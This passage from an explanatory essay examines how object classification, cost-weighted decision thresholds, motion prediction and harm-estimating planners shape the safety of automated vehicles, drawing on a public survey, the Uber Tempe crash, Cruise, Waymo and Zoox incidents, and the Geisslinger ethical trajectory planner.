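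They conclude that choosing a decision rule means choosing how much weight to give human lives against other considerations in the long run. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but the experiment covers only how objects are labelled. It doesn't show that any car would have braked differently, and a lidar might have detected the people the camera missed.

They don't recommend a matrix. One option they discuss comes from the German government's ethics commission on automated driving, which says that protecting people takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations. A strict reading would never allow the software to mistake a person for an object. The ratio $R$ would then be infinite and the threshold zero, so the car would have to treat anything with the slightest chance of being a person as a person, which would make it unusable on most streets.

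### Asking the public

Another option is to survey people, as several of the same researchers did with a philosopher and psychologists from June 2019 to November 2020. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) reports 5,045 answers from 520 participants.

Each participant saw Cityscapes street scenes with one object highlighted, and rated how bad it would be if the software put that object in each of five wrong categories. The scale had seven steps, from 1 to 1,000,000, where 1 meant no worse than mistaking a car for a bus. Participants were assigned at random to answer either as a passenger in the car or as somebody outside it.

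People answering from outside the car rated mistaking a human for drivable road at about 324,000 on average, while those answering as passengers rated it at about 55,000. These averages come from the exponents, so a few enormous answers don't dominate them. Women rated the same mistake at about 447,000 and men at about 40,000. Chan and colleagues shuffled the answers between groups a million times to see how often chance alone would produce such large differences over the whole matrix. This happened in 0.52 per cent of shuffles for passengers and outsiders, and in none for women and men. The test appears to treat every answer as independent, but each person gave about ten, so these figures probably overstate the certainty.

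Almost nobody seems to think that all mistakes are equally bad. All the groups were much closer to each other than to the default of equal costs. On the paper's measure of distance between matrices, the gap was about 4 between passengers and outsiders and a little less between women and men, but 14.4 between the participants as a whole and the default.

Chan and colleagues then put each group's average costs into a network and counted the people it overlooked. A person counted as overlooked if the network labelled no more than half of their pixels correctly. The distances in the table are the braking distances they assume for 50 and 30 km/h.

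| Source of the costs | Overlooked within 46.5 m | Overlooked within 20.6 m | Recall for people | Precision for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 745 | 90 | 91.8% | 88.2% |
| "Passengers" | 534 | 77 | 94.6% | 85.0% |
| "Outsiders" | 607 | 82 | 93.7% | 86.2% |
| Women | 599 | 81 | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Men | 550 | 79 | 94.2% | 85.6% |

Within the longer distance, the public's costs reduced the number of overlooked people by between 19 and 28 per cent, for a loss of two to three points of precision. This looks like a good bargain. (The counts are safer to use than the rates, because the paper gives a total of 2,394 people within that distance while its percentages imply about 3,940.)

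Women and "outsiders" rated overlooking a human as worse than others did, yet the costs derived from their ratings made the software overlook more humans. They also gave higher ratings to mistaking something else for a human, and only the ratio between the two costs affects the label. For example, if somebody raises the cost of a miss from 1,000 to 10,000 and the cost of a false alarm from 10 to 1,000, the ratio falls from 100 to 10. The probability threshold for labelling an object as human then rises from about 1 to 9 per cent, so the software finds fewer people.

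I think this would be the most damaging objection if the survey were meant to set real thresholds, because the participants could hardly have known that they were making the software less sensitive to people.

The survey included no question comparing a missed person with a needless stop, and it did not show respondents what effects their answers would have.

The 412 participants who rated the task's difficulty gave it an average of 3.04 out of 5, which corresponds to "challenging". One participant wrote of struggling to empathise with an AI. Those told to imagine themselves outside the car still saw every scene from inside it. The participants were volunteers who may have been unusually interested in the subject, and the categories were too coarse to support conclusions about children in particular.

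A better survey could fix most of these problems, but it would still show only what people think. Chan and colleagues point out that a majority's intuitions can lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities. If most respondents are drivers, wheelchair users may get whatever protection drivers think is reasonable. But a European Commission expert group has asked for public involvement in such choices, and the current alternative is often a default that hardly anyone would defend. A survey seems more useful for ruling out bad ratios than for finding the right one. The paper's section on industry calls the approach a possible candidate for use in design, but warns that safety depends on the whole vehicle, since a planner can sometimes compensate for a perception error.

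### What a false alarm costs

A ratio of 20 means accepting up to 20 needless reactions to bins to avoid missing one child. Whether that is sensible depends on the reaction. Easing off the accelerator delays the trip by a few seconds, but braking hard can cause a crash. Developers have sometimes accepted slower reactions to avoid needless hard braking, as Uber did when it built a delay into emergency braking on its test cars.

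A crash involving Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, is recent evidence of the harm. On 28 April 2024, a Zoox test vehicle was driving itself in San Francisco, with a safety driver on board, when a motorcycle came up quickly from behind between the lanes. According to the recall chronology published by NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, the software wrongly anticipated a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle from behind. NHTSA opened an investigation that May, after two such crashes injured motorcyclists.

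According to Claims Journal (2025), Zoox reported that its software could brake too hard when a motorcycle or bicycle approached quickly from behind, or when the light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crossing. The recall covered 258 vehicles, by NHTSA's count, and Zoox had already updated their software by November 2024. NHTSA found that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries.

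False alarms affect safety as well as comfort. In the Zoox crashes, needless braking hurt the kind of people that cautious software is supposed to protect. Weighting missed detections much more heavily than false alarms may lower the risk to a child at the kerb while raising it for a motorcyclist behind the car.

These cases show that needless braking can injure people, but not how often it does, because they don't include the distance driven. They also don't show that a wrong label caused the braking. The software seems to have detected the motorcycles and cyclists and then wrongly predicted what would happen next. But braking for a bin labelled as a child would create the same danger from vehicles behind.

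Ten weeks after that recall, Zoox filed another for the opposite kind of error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a rare situation in which a vehicle has stopped or almost stopped with a person lying right next to it. The software could lose track of the person and let the vehicle drive off.

The right ratio differs greatly between the two situations. A stationary car that waits for somebody who isn't there delays its passengers and perhaps the traffic behind, so waiting makes sense even if there is only a tiny chance of a person being there. At 50 km/h with a motorcycle close behind, braking hard for the same tiny chance could easily do more harm than good. A single cost matrix for every speed and street cannot allow for this. Developers would need costs that change with the situation, and evidence that the resulting thresholds are safe.

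## How the label sets the predicted path and the braking

A label affects people's safety only when other software acts on it. The prediction software acts on it through motion models, which are rules or learned patterns for how a kind of object moves.

The simplest motion model extends an object's current movement in a straight line:

$$p(t)=p_0+vt$$

Here $p_0$ is the object's current position, $v$ is its velocity and $p(t)$ is its position $t$ seconds later. For a bin, the software can set $v$ to zero. For a car, it can curve the predicted path to follow the lane on its map. For a pedestrian, it usually needs several possible paths with a probability for each, because someone standing still now may be walking a second later.

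If a child standing at the kerb, one metre from a car's path, steps out at 1.4 metres per second, the child reaches that path in 0.7 seconds. A car at 40 km/h covers 8 metres in that time. If the system has labelled the child "bin", the predicted path never meets the car's, so the prediction does not trigger braking. If the label is "pedestrian", some predicted paths cross the car's, and the planner can slow the car to 20 km/h before the child moves.

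The label matters less once the child starts walking, because her track then shows an object moving toward the road at walking pace, which a bin would not do. Whether the system uses the track to correct the "bin" label depends on how the engineers combined the two.

In the test cars that Uber ran in 2018, for example, the software gave most objects a goal based on their label, according to the NTSB. It then combined that goal with the object's past positions to predict its path. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane got the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary and counted it as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crossing had no explicit goal either, but the software could predict their path from their measured movement as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

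Newer systems mostly replace such rules with a neural network trained on recorded movements. The label is then one input among several, so a wrong label shifts the probabilities of the predicted paths instead of switching the car from one rule to another. This also makes it harder to work out how much the label contributed to a prediction.

### What a second of indecision costs

If a car travels at speed $v$, takes $t$ seconds to start braking and then slows at a constant rate $a$, it stops after a distance of

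$$d = vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, firm braking at 7 m/s² stops the car in 8.8 metres once the brakes act. Each second of delay in deciding to brake adds 11.1 metres, more than the braking distance.

The harm rises unevenly with the delay in braking. Suppose a child steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h. If the car takes half a second to start braking, it stops about 60 centimetres short of her. If it takes a full second, it hits her at about 30 km/h. After 1.35 seconds without braking, it hits her at 40 km/h.

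Braking also takes time to build up. Engineers often limit jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, so that the car doesn't throw its passengers forward. The 2018 Uber system had a limit of 5 m/s³, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s². At 40 km/h, that limit alone increases the stopping distance from 8.8 to 16 metres, the same increase as a delay of about two-thirds of a second before braking. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which reduces the distance to 10.7 metres.

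### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was heading north through Tempe, Arizona, at about 72 km/h. The road was dry and had street lighting. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across it from the car's left, at a place with no crossing. The car hit her at 63 km/h and she died at the scene.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the software recorded:

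| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | Drove on |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays put | Drove on |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays put | Drove on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying put and the left lane | Drove on |
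| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays put | Drove on |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays put, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Began a one-second suppression of braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | The safety driver turned the wheel |

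(The first label comes from radar and the rest from lidar. The text of the NTSB's earlier automation report gives the first label as "other", but its table agrees with this one.)

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but until the last 1.2 seconds the software never predicted a path that would put her in front of the car, so its predictions gave no reason to brake. Whenever her label changed, the software discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions, it generally predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for the software to record a few positions, it applied its goal for vehicles and bicycles and predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

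At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classed the woman as an "other" object and assumed she would stay still, so it planned to pass her on the right. That plan was dangerous because she was walking from left to right, into the car's planned path. By the next label change, 0.3 seconds later, the plan no longer worked.

The speeds in the NTSB's table imply that the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision, when the software labelled the pedestrian a bicycle that would stay in the left lane. Under Uber's limits on braking and jerk, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, not counting any delay in the brakes. If the software had predicted her path correctly at that moment, the car could probably have stopped in time without emergency braking.

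The label "pedestrian" alone might not have saved her. The software had no goal for people who cross the road away from a crossing, so it would have had to keep the label long enough to predict her path from her measured movement. Each switch between "pedestrian" and "other" would have erased the record of that movement. The NTSB says that the system never labelled her a pedestrian because she was not at a crossing, but it doesn't explain how the missing crossing affected the label as well as the prediction.

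### The one-second suppression

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. It then withheld braking for one second, or until the safety driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently.

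After the one-second suppression, the car braked up to its limits if it could still avoid the collision within them. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The safety driver got no alert when the suppression began. In Tempe, the alert came a fifth of a second before impact.

Removing the suppression, which people often single out as the fatal flaw, would have achieved little unless Uber had also relaxed the other limits. The car was about 22 metres away when the suppression began. If it had started braking at once under the old jerk limit, it would have hit her at roughly 56 km/h instead of 63. Under the later limit of 20 m/s³, it would have hit her at about 37 km/h. Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if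 it had reached that level instantly. Real brakes take time to reach full force, so even braking that hard would have made it very close.

Braking a little earlier could still have prevented the car from hitting the woman. Volvo simulated how the car's factory-fitted emergency braking would have handled 20 variations of her walk, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the 20 runs, the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

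That system was switched off because Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's own, partly because the radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. The NTSB concludes that switching it off without replacing all of its capabilities removed a layer of protection.

### Causes other than the labels

The safety driver was supposed to catch what the software missed. The NTSB found that she was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. The car entered the straight stretch of road 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculates that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point.

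Uber had made the driver's job harder. It had cut the crew from two people to one, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown drivers looking at their phones. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* says that Uber's self-driving division had a technical system safety team but no formal safety plan and no standalone operational safety division or safety manager at the time. It also says that the division's training prepared drivers for people crossing the road outside crosswalks. Uber evidently knew this happened, but its software had no provision for it, even though its test cars had covered that route about 50,000 times.

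The NTSB says the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It says Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the drop in attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. It attributes all three failings to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing causes it lists are the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

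The investigators mention the classifier in a finding rather than in the probable cause. The finding is that Uber did not adequately manage the known limits of its system, including its failure to classify the woman correctly and predict her path. That ranking makes sense for an agency that aims to prevent crashes, since anyone testing an experimental classifier should expect mistakes. The wrong labels still contributed to her death, but only because no other safeguard made up for them. The car would probably have braked in time if the label had been steady and correct, if the system had kept her past positions, if the driver had been attentive or, on Volvo's figures, if the factory braking system had been active.

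Uber changed the software before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new version kept an object's past positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, dropped the suppression and braked even when that could only make a crash less severe. Uber also ran the sensor data from Tempe through a version from September 2018. It told the NTSB that this version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross and began braking with more than 4 seconds left. This was Uber's own simulation, and because the software had changed in several ways, the result can't show how much of the improvement came from the better label.

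### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the lane of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, ran over her and dragged her about 6 metres.

Cruise (2024) filed two reports with a California regulator about the crash, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged their timelines. According to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the woman stepped onto the crossing against the signal 7.9 seconds before the taxi hit her, and the taxi's sensors had a clear view of her.

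The software was tracking her as a pedestrian and predicted that she would clear the vehicle's lane before it reached her, so the vehicle kept accelerating, from about 9 to 22 km/h, while she was in front of it. She did leave the lane, as predicted. But Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, so the driving was questionable even though the label and the prediction were correct.

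She then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not check whether the two might hit each other. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. Less than a second later, the taxi's software stopped tracking her continuously and from then on labelled her a pedestrian only intermittently.

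The pedestrian landed in the taxi's lane about 6.5 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The taxi sent its first braking command half a second after she landed and hit her at 30 km/h, having slowed by less than 1 km/h. It braked because its software, which was no longer tracking a pedestrian, had detected occupied space in the lane and treated it as a possible vulnerable road user. Unlabelled obstacle detection worked as a backup here, but too late to help much.

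Cruise and Koopman disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided her. Cruise said in a blog post that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would just have prevented contact, and Koopman cites that figure to argue that stopping in time was physically possible. However, she had only just landed in the lane at that moment, so software that waited for her to appear there would have had to react instantly.

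The taxi had a better opportunity in the two seconds before that, just after the Nissan hit the woman in the next lane, but it neither braked nor slowed. Exponent says that the taxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to that collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own deadline, which came about two seconds after the collision. Exponent argues more convincingly that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, because people typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

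After a crash, the software also classified the type of collision, which determined whether the taxi made an emergency stop or pulled over to the outermost lane. Its track of the woman was inaccurate, so it put her in the wrong place, classified a frontal collision as a side impact, and selected the pull-over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the edge of that lane marked wrongly, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop.

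The taxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then drove on with the woman underneath and reached 12 km/h. Her feet and lower legs were in a side camera's view throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not label or track them. The taxi stopped because her body was slowing a wheel, and the software registered the mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have required a remote operator's approval before moving again.

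Exponent says that the on-and-off pedestrian label did not contribute to this second movement, because the software treated everything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian when choosing how to respond to a collision. A better object classifier would therefore not have directly changed the response, but a better estimate of where she was or a correct map might have. The Cruise crash supports Cunneen and colleagues' claim only if "classification" includes identifying what has just happened to a person as well as what kind of object they are.

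### The Waymo collision in Santa Monica

A car can also detect a person, brake and still hit them. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue facing the other way and crossed quickly through the gap between it and a large SUV ahead. The Waymo was doing 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone, about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked, hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

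Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that Waymo described a child running out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB's video evidence shows her leaving a car in a queue. Waymo also said that its car had performed as planned. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the company said the system detected the child and slowed the car. The NTSB confirms the braking from video, but its account doesn't include the speed at impact or the label the software gave her.

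In a case like this, even a perfect label may come too late. A car can't classify a child it can't see, and its speed at the moment she appears limits what it can do afterwards. If she appears at distance $d$, the highest speed from which the car can still stop in time is

$$v=a\left(\sqrt{t^2+\frac{2d}{a}}-t\right).$$

A small difference in approach speed can matter more than a better classifier. For example, if a child appears 5 metres ahead of a car that takes 0.3 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s², the highest speed from which it can stop in time is about 6.5 metres per second, or 15 mph. At 17 mph, the car would hit her at about 10 mph. At the posted limit of 25 mph, it would hit her at about 23 mph. These distances and times are invented, so they can't show whether driving at 15 mph would have prevented the collision in Santa Monica.

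A cautious car would therefore have to respond to the place and time as well as to the objects it has detected. For example, it would have to slow down beside a row of stopped cars at school drop-off before it detects a pedestrian.

US regulators are also examining this. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 Waymo vehicles. The investigation covers whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby, how the system should behave in school zones, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB is investigating separately. In early September 2026, its page on the collision had only the preliminary account from March, with no probable cause.

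NHTSA had opened another inquiry into Waymo the previous October, after one of its cars failed to stop for a school bus in Atlanta. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* reports that Waymo cars were still illegally passing school buses in Austin, Texas, after several attempts to fix the problem. The report doesn't say whether the cars failed to recognise the buses or recognised them but responded wrongly. A school bus has the same size and shape whether it is waiting in traffic or letting children off, so the software also has to detect its flashing lights and stop sign to predict that a child may cross.

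## How mass and speed enter the estimate of harm

Cars run over leaves, twigs and plastic bags all the time, and a car that braked hard for each one would endanger whoever was behind it. So a planner has to estimate how bad it would be to hit an object, as well as predict where the object will be. Developers publish very little about how their software makes that estimate. The best public evidence comes from a Waymo recall involving a pole.

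### Waymo's damage scores

On 21 May 2024, a driverless Waymo taxi with no passengers was pulling over in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, when it drove into a wooden utility pole. According to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo issues another recall after driverless taxi crash* (2024), the car was travelling at 8 mph (13 km/h) and the pole stood at street level behind yellow lines, not on a kerb. The crash damaged the car and hurt nobody.

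Waymo recalled the software on 672 vehicles. According to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a car could hit a pole when four conditions coincided. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard edge between it and the drivable surface. The perception system had given the pole a "low damage score". The pole was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

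Waymo doesn't define the damage score, explain how the software calculates it or mention mass. The score could refer to damage to the car, the object or people. Waymo also left the field for the cause of the defect blank. But the software can't score an object it hasn't detected, so the car's sensors had apparently found the object, and the software misjudged how much hitting it would matter.

According to The Robot Report, Waymo says the software update corrects the low score and a map update adds the missing road edge. If the crash required all four conditions, either change alone should have been enough to prevent it.

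Waymo's May 2025 recall of 1,212 vehicles, which concerned collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, is less informative. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object or how it responded, so the fault could lie at nearly any stage from the sensors to the planner. NHTSA had asked about seven such collisions, and Waymo told it about nine more. None caused an injury. Waymo had finished installing the improved software in December 2024, and it claims only that the update made these collisions much less likely.

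Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether damage scores played a part in those cases. But a chain across a driveway is hard to score from its size and shape, because it is thin, gets few lidar points and weighs little. Its weight is also nearly irrelevant, because a car that hits the chain pulls on the posts at either end, just as a car that hits a utility pole pushes against the ground the pole stands in.

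NHTSA opened a wider investigation in May 2024 after 22 reports of Waymo cars crashing or behaving unexpectedly, and closed it in July 2025, citing both recalls, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). By then NHTSA had 367 reports, 109 involving crashes and one involving an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

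### A cat under the car

Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a Waymo taxi in San Francisco ran over KitKat, a cat that lived in a corner shop and was popular in the neighbourhood. According to Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, the taxi had stopped at the kerb, and while its passengers were getting in, the cat sat down partly under the front right corner. A pedestrian crouched and seemed to reach for the cat, which moved further under the car. The pedestrian stepped back onto the pavement, the taxi pulled away, and its rear right tyre hit the cat. NHTSA already had records of 14 collisions between Waymo cars and animals, at least five of which killed the animal.

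The report describes the cat's movements in some detail, but people can reconstruct those afterwards from recordings, so the description doesn't establish what the software had detected when the taxi pulled away. The sensors may never have picked up the cat, or the software may have detected it and lost it once it was under the car, or kept track of it and given it a low damage score. These failures would need different repairs. The public evidence doesn't favour any of them, so it would be wrong to cite KitKat as an example of software giving an animal too low a damage score to stop for.

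Zoox's recall over people lying beside a stopped vehicle shows that an automated car can lose track of even a person close to it. The KitKat case raises a separate question about values. A cat weighs perhaps 5 kilograms and poses no danger to anyone in the taxi, so a harm estimate that counts only injuries to people gives it a value of zero, however well the sensors work.

### Who takes the change in speed

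In a crash, the danger to the people inside a vehicle depends heavily on how much the vehicle's speed changes during the impact. Crash researchers call this change delta-v ($\Delta v$). A car that hits a wall at 50 km/h and stops has a delta-v of 50 km/h.

Suppose an automated car A meets another car B head-on and the two stay together after the impact. They push on each other with equal force for the same length of time, so

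$$m_A\,\Delta v_A=m_B\,\Delta v_B,$$

where $m$ is mass. Since they end up moving at the same speed, the two changes must also add up to the closing speed $u$, the speed at which the cars were approaching each other. Solving the two equations gives

$$\Delta v_B=u\,\frac{m_A}{m_A+m_B},\qquad \Delta v_A=u\,\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}.$$

Each car's change in speed depends on the other car's share of the total mass. For an automated car of 2,000 kilograms and a closing speed of 15 metres per second, the results are:

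| Mass of the other car | Other car's change in speed | Automated car's change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 10 m/s | 5 m/s |
| 2,500 kg | 6.7 m/s | 8.3 m/s |

If the automated car can't avoid hitting one of these two, hitting the small car is better for its own passengers, but hitting the big one is better for the people outside it. The software would do the same multiplication either way, and its designers would decide whose harm it should keep low.

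Slowing down gives a better result than either choice of target. If the automated car brakes enough to cut the closing speed from 15 to 10 metres per second and then hits the small car, the small car's change in speed falls from 10 to 6.7 metres per second, the same as the big car's would have been without braking. The automated car's own change falls to 3.3. Both figures fall because braking reduces the closing speed itself, while the choice of target only affects how that speed is divided between the two vehicles.

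For the child at the kerb, even a 100 per cent error in mass makes almost no difference to the estimate of harm. In a collision with this car, a child of 15 kilograms would take 99.3 per cent of the change in speed, and a child of 30 kilograms would take 98.5 per cent. These figures are rough because they assume that the child stays attached to the car, which a pedestrian doesn't really do. The software needs to get the impact speed right and recognise that the object is a person.

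### The heavier car and the helmet

Lin uses the choice between a heavy and a light vehicle to show that reducing harm can be unfair. Suppose an automated car must hit either a large SUV or a small hatchback. A program designed to protect others will steer toward the SUV, for the reason given in the table. Some people buy large cars to be safe in a crash, and this program would target them because of that protection.

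In a related case, the car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. The helmet doesn't change the rider's delta-v, but it makes a serious head injury less likely. A program that minimises harm therefore hits the rider who took the precaution. If motorcyclists learned that cars worked this way, some might stop wearing helmets.

A program that instead hit the rider without a helmet, to reward helmet use, would cause the worse injury to punish someone. Lin's point is that neither rule is attractive. A camera can detect a helmet, and software can roughly estimate a car's mass from its category, so these choices need much less information than ones that depend on a person's age or character. But these cases are thought experiments. In the two Waymo recalls, the software misjudged obstacles rather than selecting a victim.

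### A planner that calculates harm

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in a journal in 2023) describes a planner that makes this kind of comparison openly. The planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each would create for every road user, including the automated car. It follows the path with the lowest total penalty for one time step, then repeats the process. The code is open source.

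The risk figure is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts other road users' most likely paths and the uncertainty around them, and the software calculates the collision probability from that uncertainty. For each road user, it keeps the highest risk at any moment along the path, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments aren't independent.

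The harm model starts with the change in speed. Geisslinger and colleagues use the earlier formula for $\Delta v_A$, but extend the closing speed $u$ to crashes at any angle:

$$u=\sqrt{v_A^2-2v_Av_B\cos\alpha+v_B^2}$$

Here $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the two speeds and $\alpha$ is the angle between the directions of travel. In a head-on crash, the angle is 180 degrees and $u$ is simply $v_A+v_B$. A second equation turns the change in speed into a number between 0 and 1:

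$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

$H$ is the probability of an injury of grade 3 ("serious") or higher on a standard six-grade scale. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to US crash records, and $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact.

The software uses the object's label to choose between two versions of the harm model, one for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. It ignores damage to property, so it counts no harm to a bin. If the classifier labels a child "bin", the software leaves the child out of the harm estimate as well as the predicted paths. If the classifier instead passed on a 5 per cent chance that the object was a child, the software could multiply that chance by the harm to a child and get a figure above zero.

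For paths that stay below a maximum risk, the planner adds up the costs of risk, lost time and discomfort. If no path meets that limit, it considers only risk. The risk cost combines four principles:

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $J_B$, overall risk | The average risk across all road users |
| $J_E$, equality | The average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
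| $J_M$, the worst-off | The greatest harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely |
| $J_R$, responsibility | The risk to people who helped to create the danger, which then counts for less |

The weights $w$ determine how much each principle counts. Geisslinger and colleagues leave their values to public debate and further research.

Applying the model to the two cars in the earlier table shows what impartiality would mean. This example uses invented constants of $c_0=5$ and $c_1=0.4$ per metre per second, and sets $c_{\text{area}}$ to zero. It assumes that each car carries one person and that a crash is certain.

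| Target | Harm in the other car | Harm in the automated car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg car | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 2,500 kg car | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

A selfish planner hits the small car, whereas one that minimises total harm, inequality or the worst single harm hits the big one. The responsibility term also favours hitting the big car, because Geisslinger and colleagues assign motor vehicles a little responsibility that depends on their mass, on the grounds that heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road. Lin's objection from the SUV's owner would therefore apply to their planner. They could reply that this owner's choice of car had already put everyone else at greater risk.

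The result also depends on how many people are in each car. With two people in the big car, hitting it gives a total of 0.34, slightly worse than hitting the small one. The equations contain no term for the number of people in a vehicle, and it would often be hard to count them with sensors.

### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that counted only the automated car's risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They set all four weights equal, and they left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car.

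Geisslinger and colleagues looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk had lower risks than the standard one for every group. The ethical planner gave pedestrians and cyclists much lower risks than the selfish one did, while the car's own risk stayed similar. This result was to be expected, because the risk figures come from the same formulas that define the risk the ethical planner was designed to minimise. The simulated crashes are a more independent check, and the advantage was smaller there. Harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute partly to inaccuracies in the risk model and partly to the small number of crashes.

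The only uncertainty in the simulations was about where road users would go, so they didn't test what happens when the software mistakes a person for an object.

The untested responsibility principle looks like the weakest part of the design. The software calculates the area that each road user could physically and legally reach, and assigns them responsibility for collisions outside it. A child who runs into the road illegally could therefore count for less in the overall risk. The planner does not use personal characteristics such as age, in line with the legal ban on weighing them, so it can't make allowances for a four-year-old. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, that software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for their life.

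There may also be a slip in the mathematics. Geisslinger and colleagues intend that the planner should never gain by raising a responsible person's risk. But in the printed equations, the overall risk is an average over $N$ road users while the responsibility term is a plain sum. The combined weight on one person's risk is therefore

$$w_B\left(\frac{1}{N}-r\right),$$

where $r$ is that person's share of responsibility. With four road users and an $r$ of 0.5, it is negative, and the two terms together reward the planner for putting that person in danger. The equality and worst-off terms may outweigh this, and the code may well handle it correctly, but anyone who wants to use the principle should check.

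### Later planners

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) published a critique in the same journal, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) summarise the objections in the debate: the planner takes some principles out of context, and these can conflict in certain scenarios. Such a conflict could arise in the two-car example above if the big car holds two people. Minimising total harm then points to the small car, while minimising the worst harm to any one person still points to the big one.

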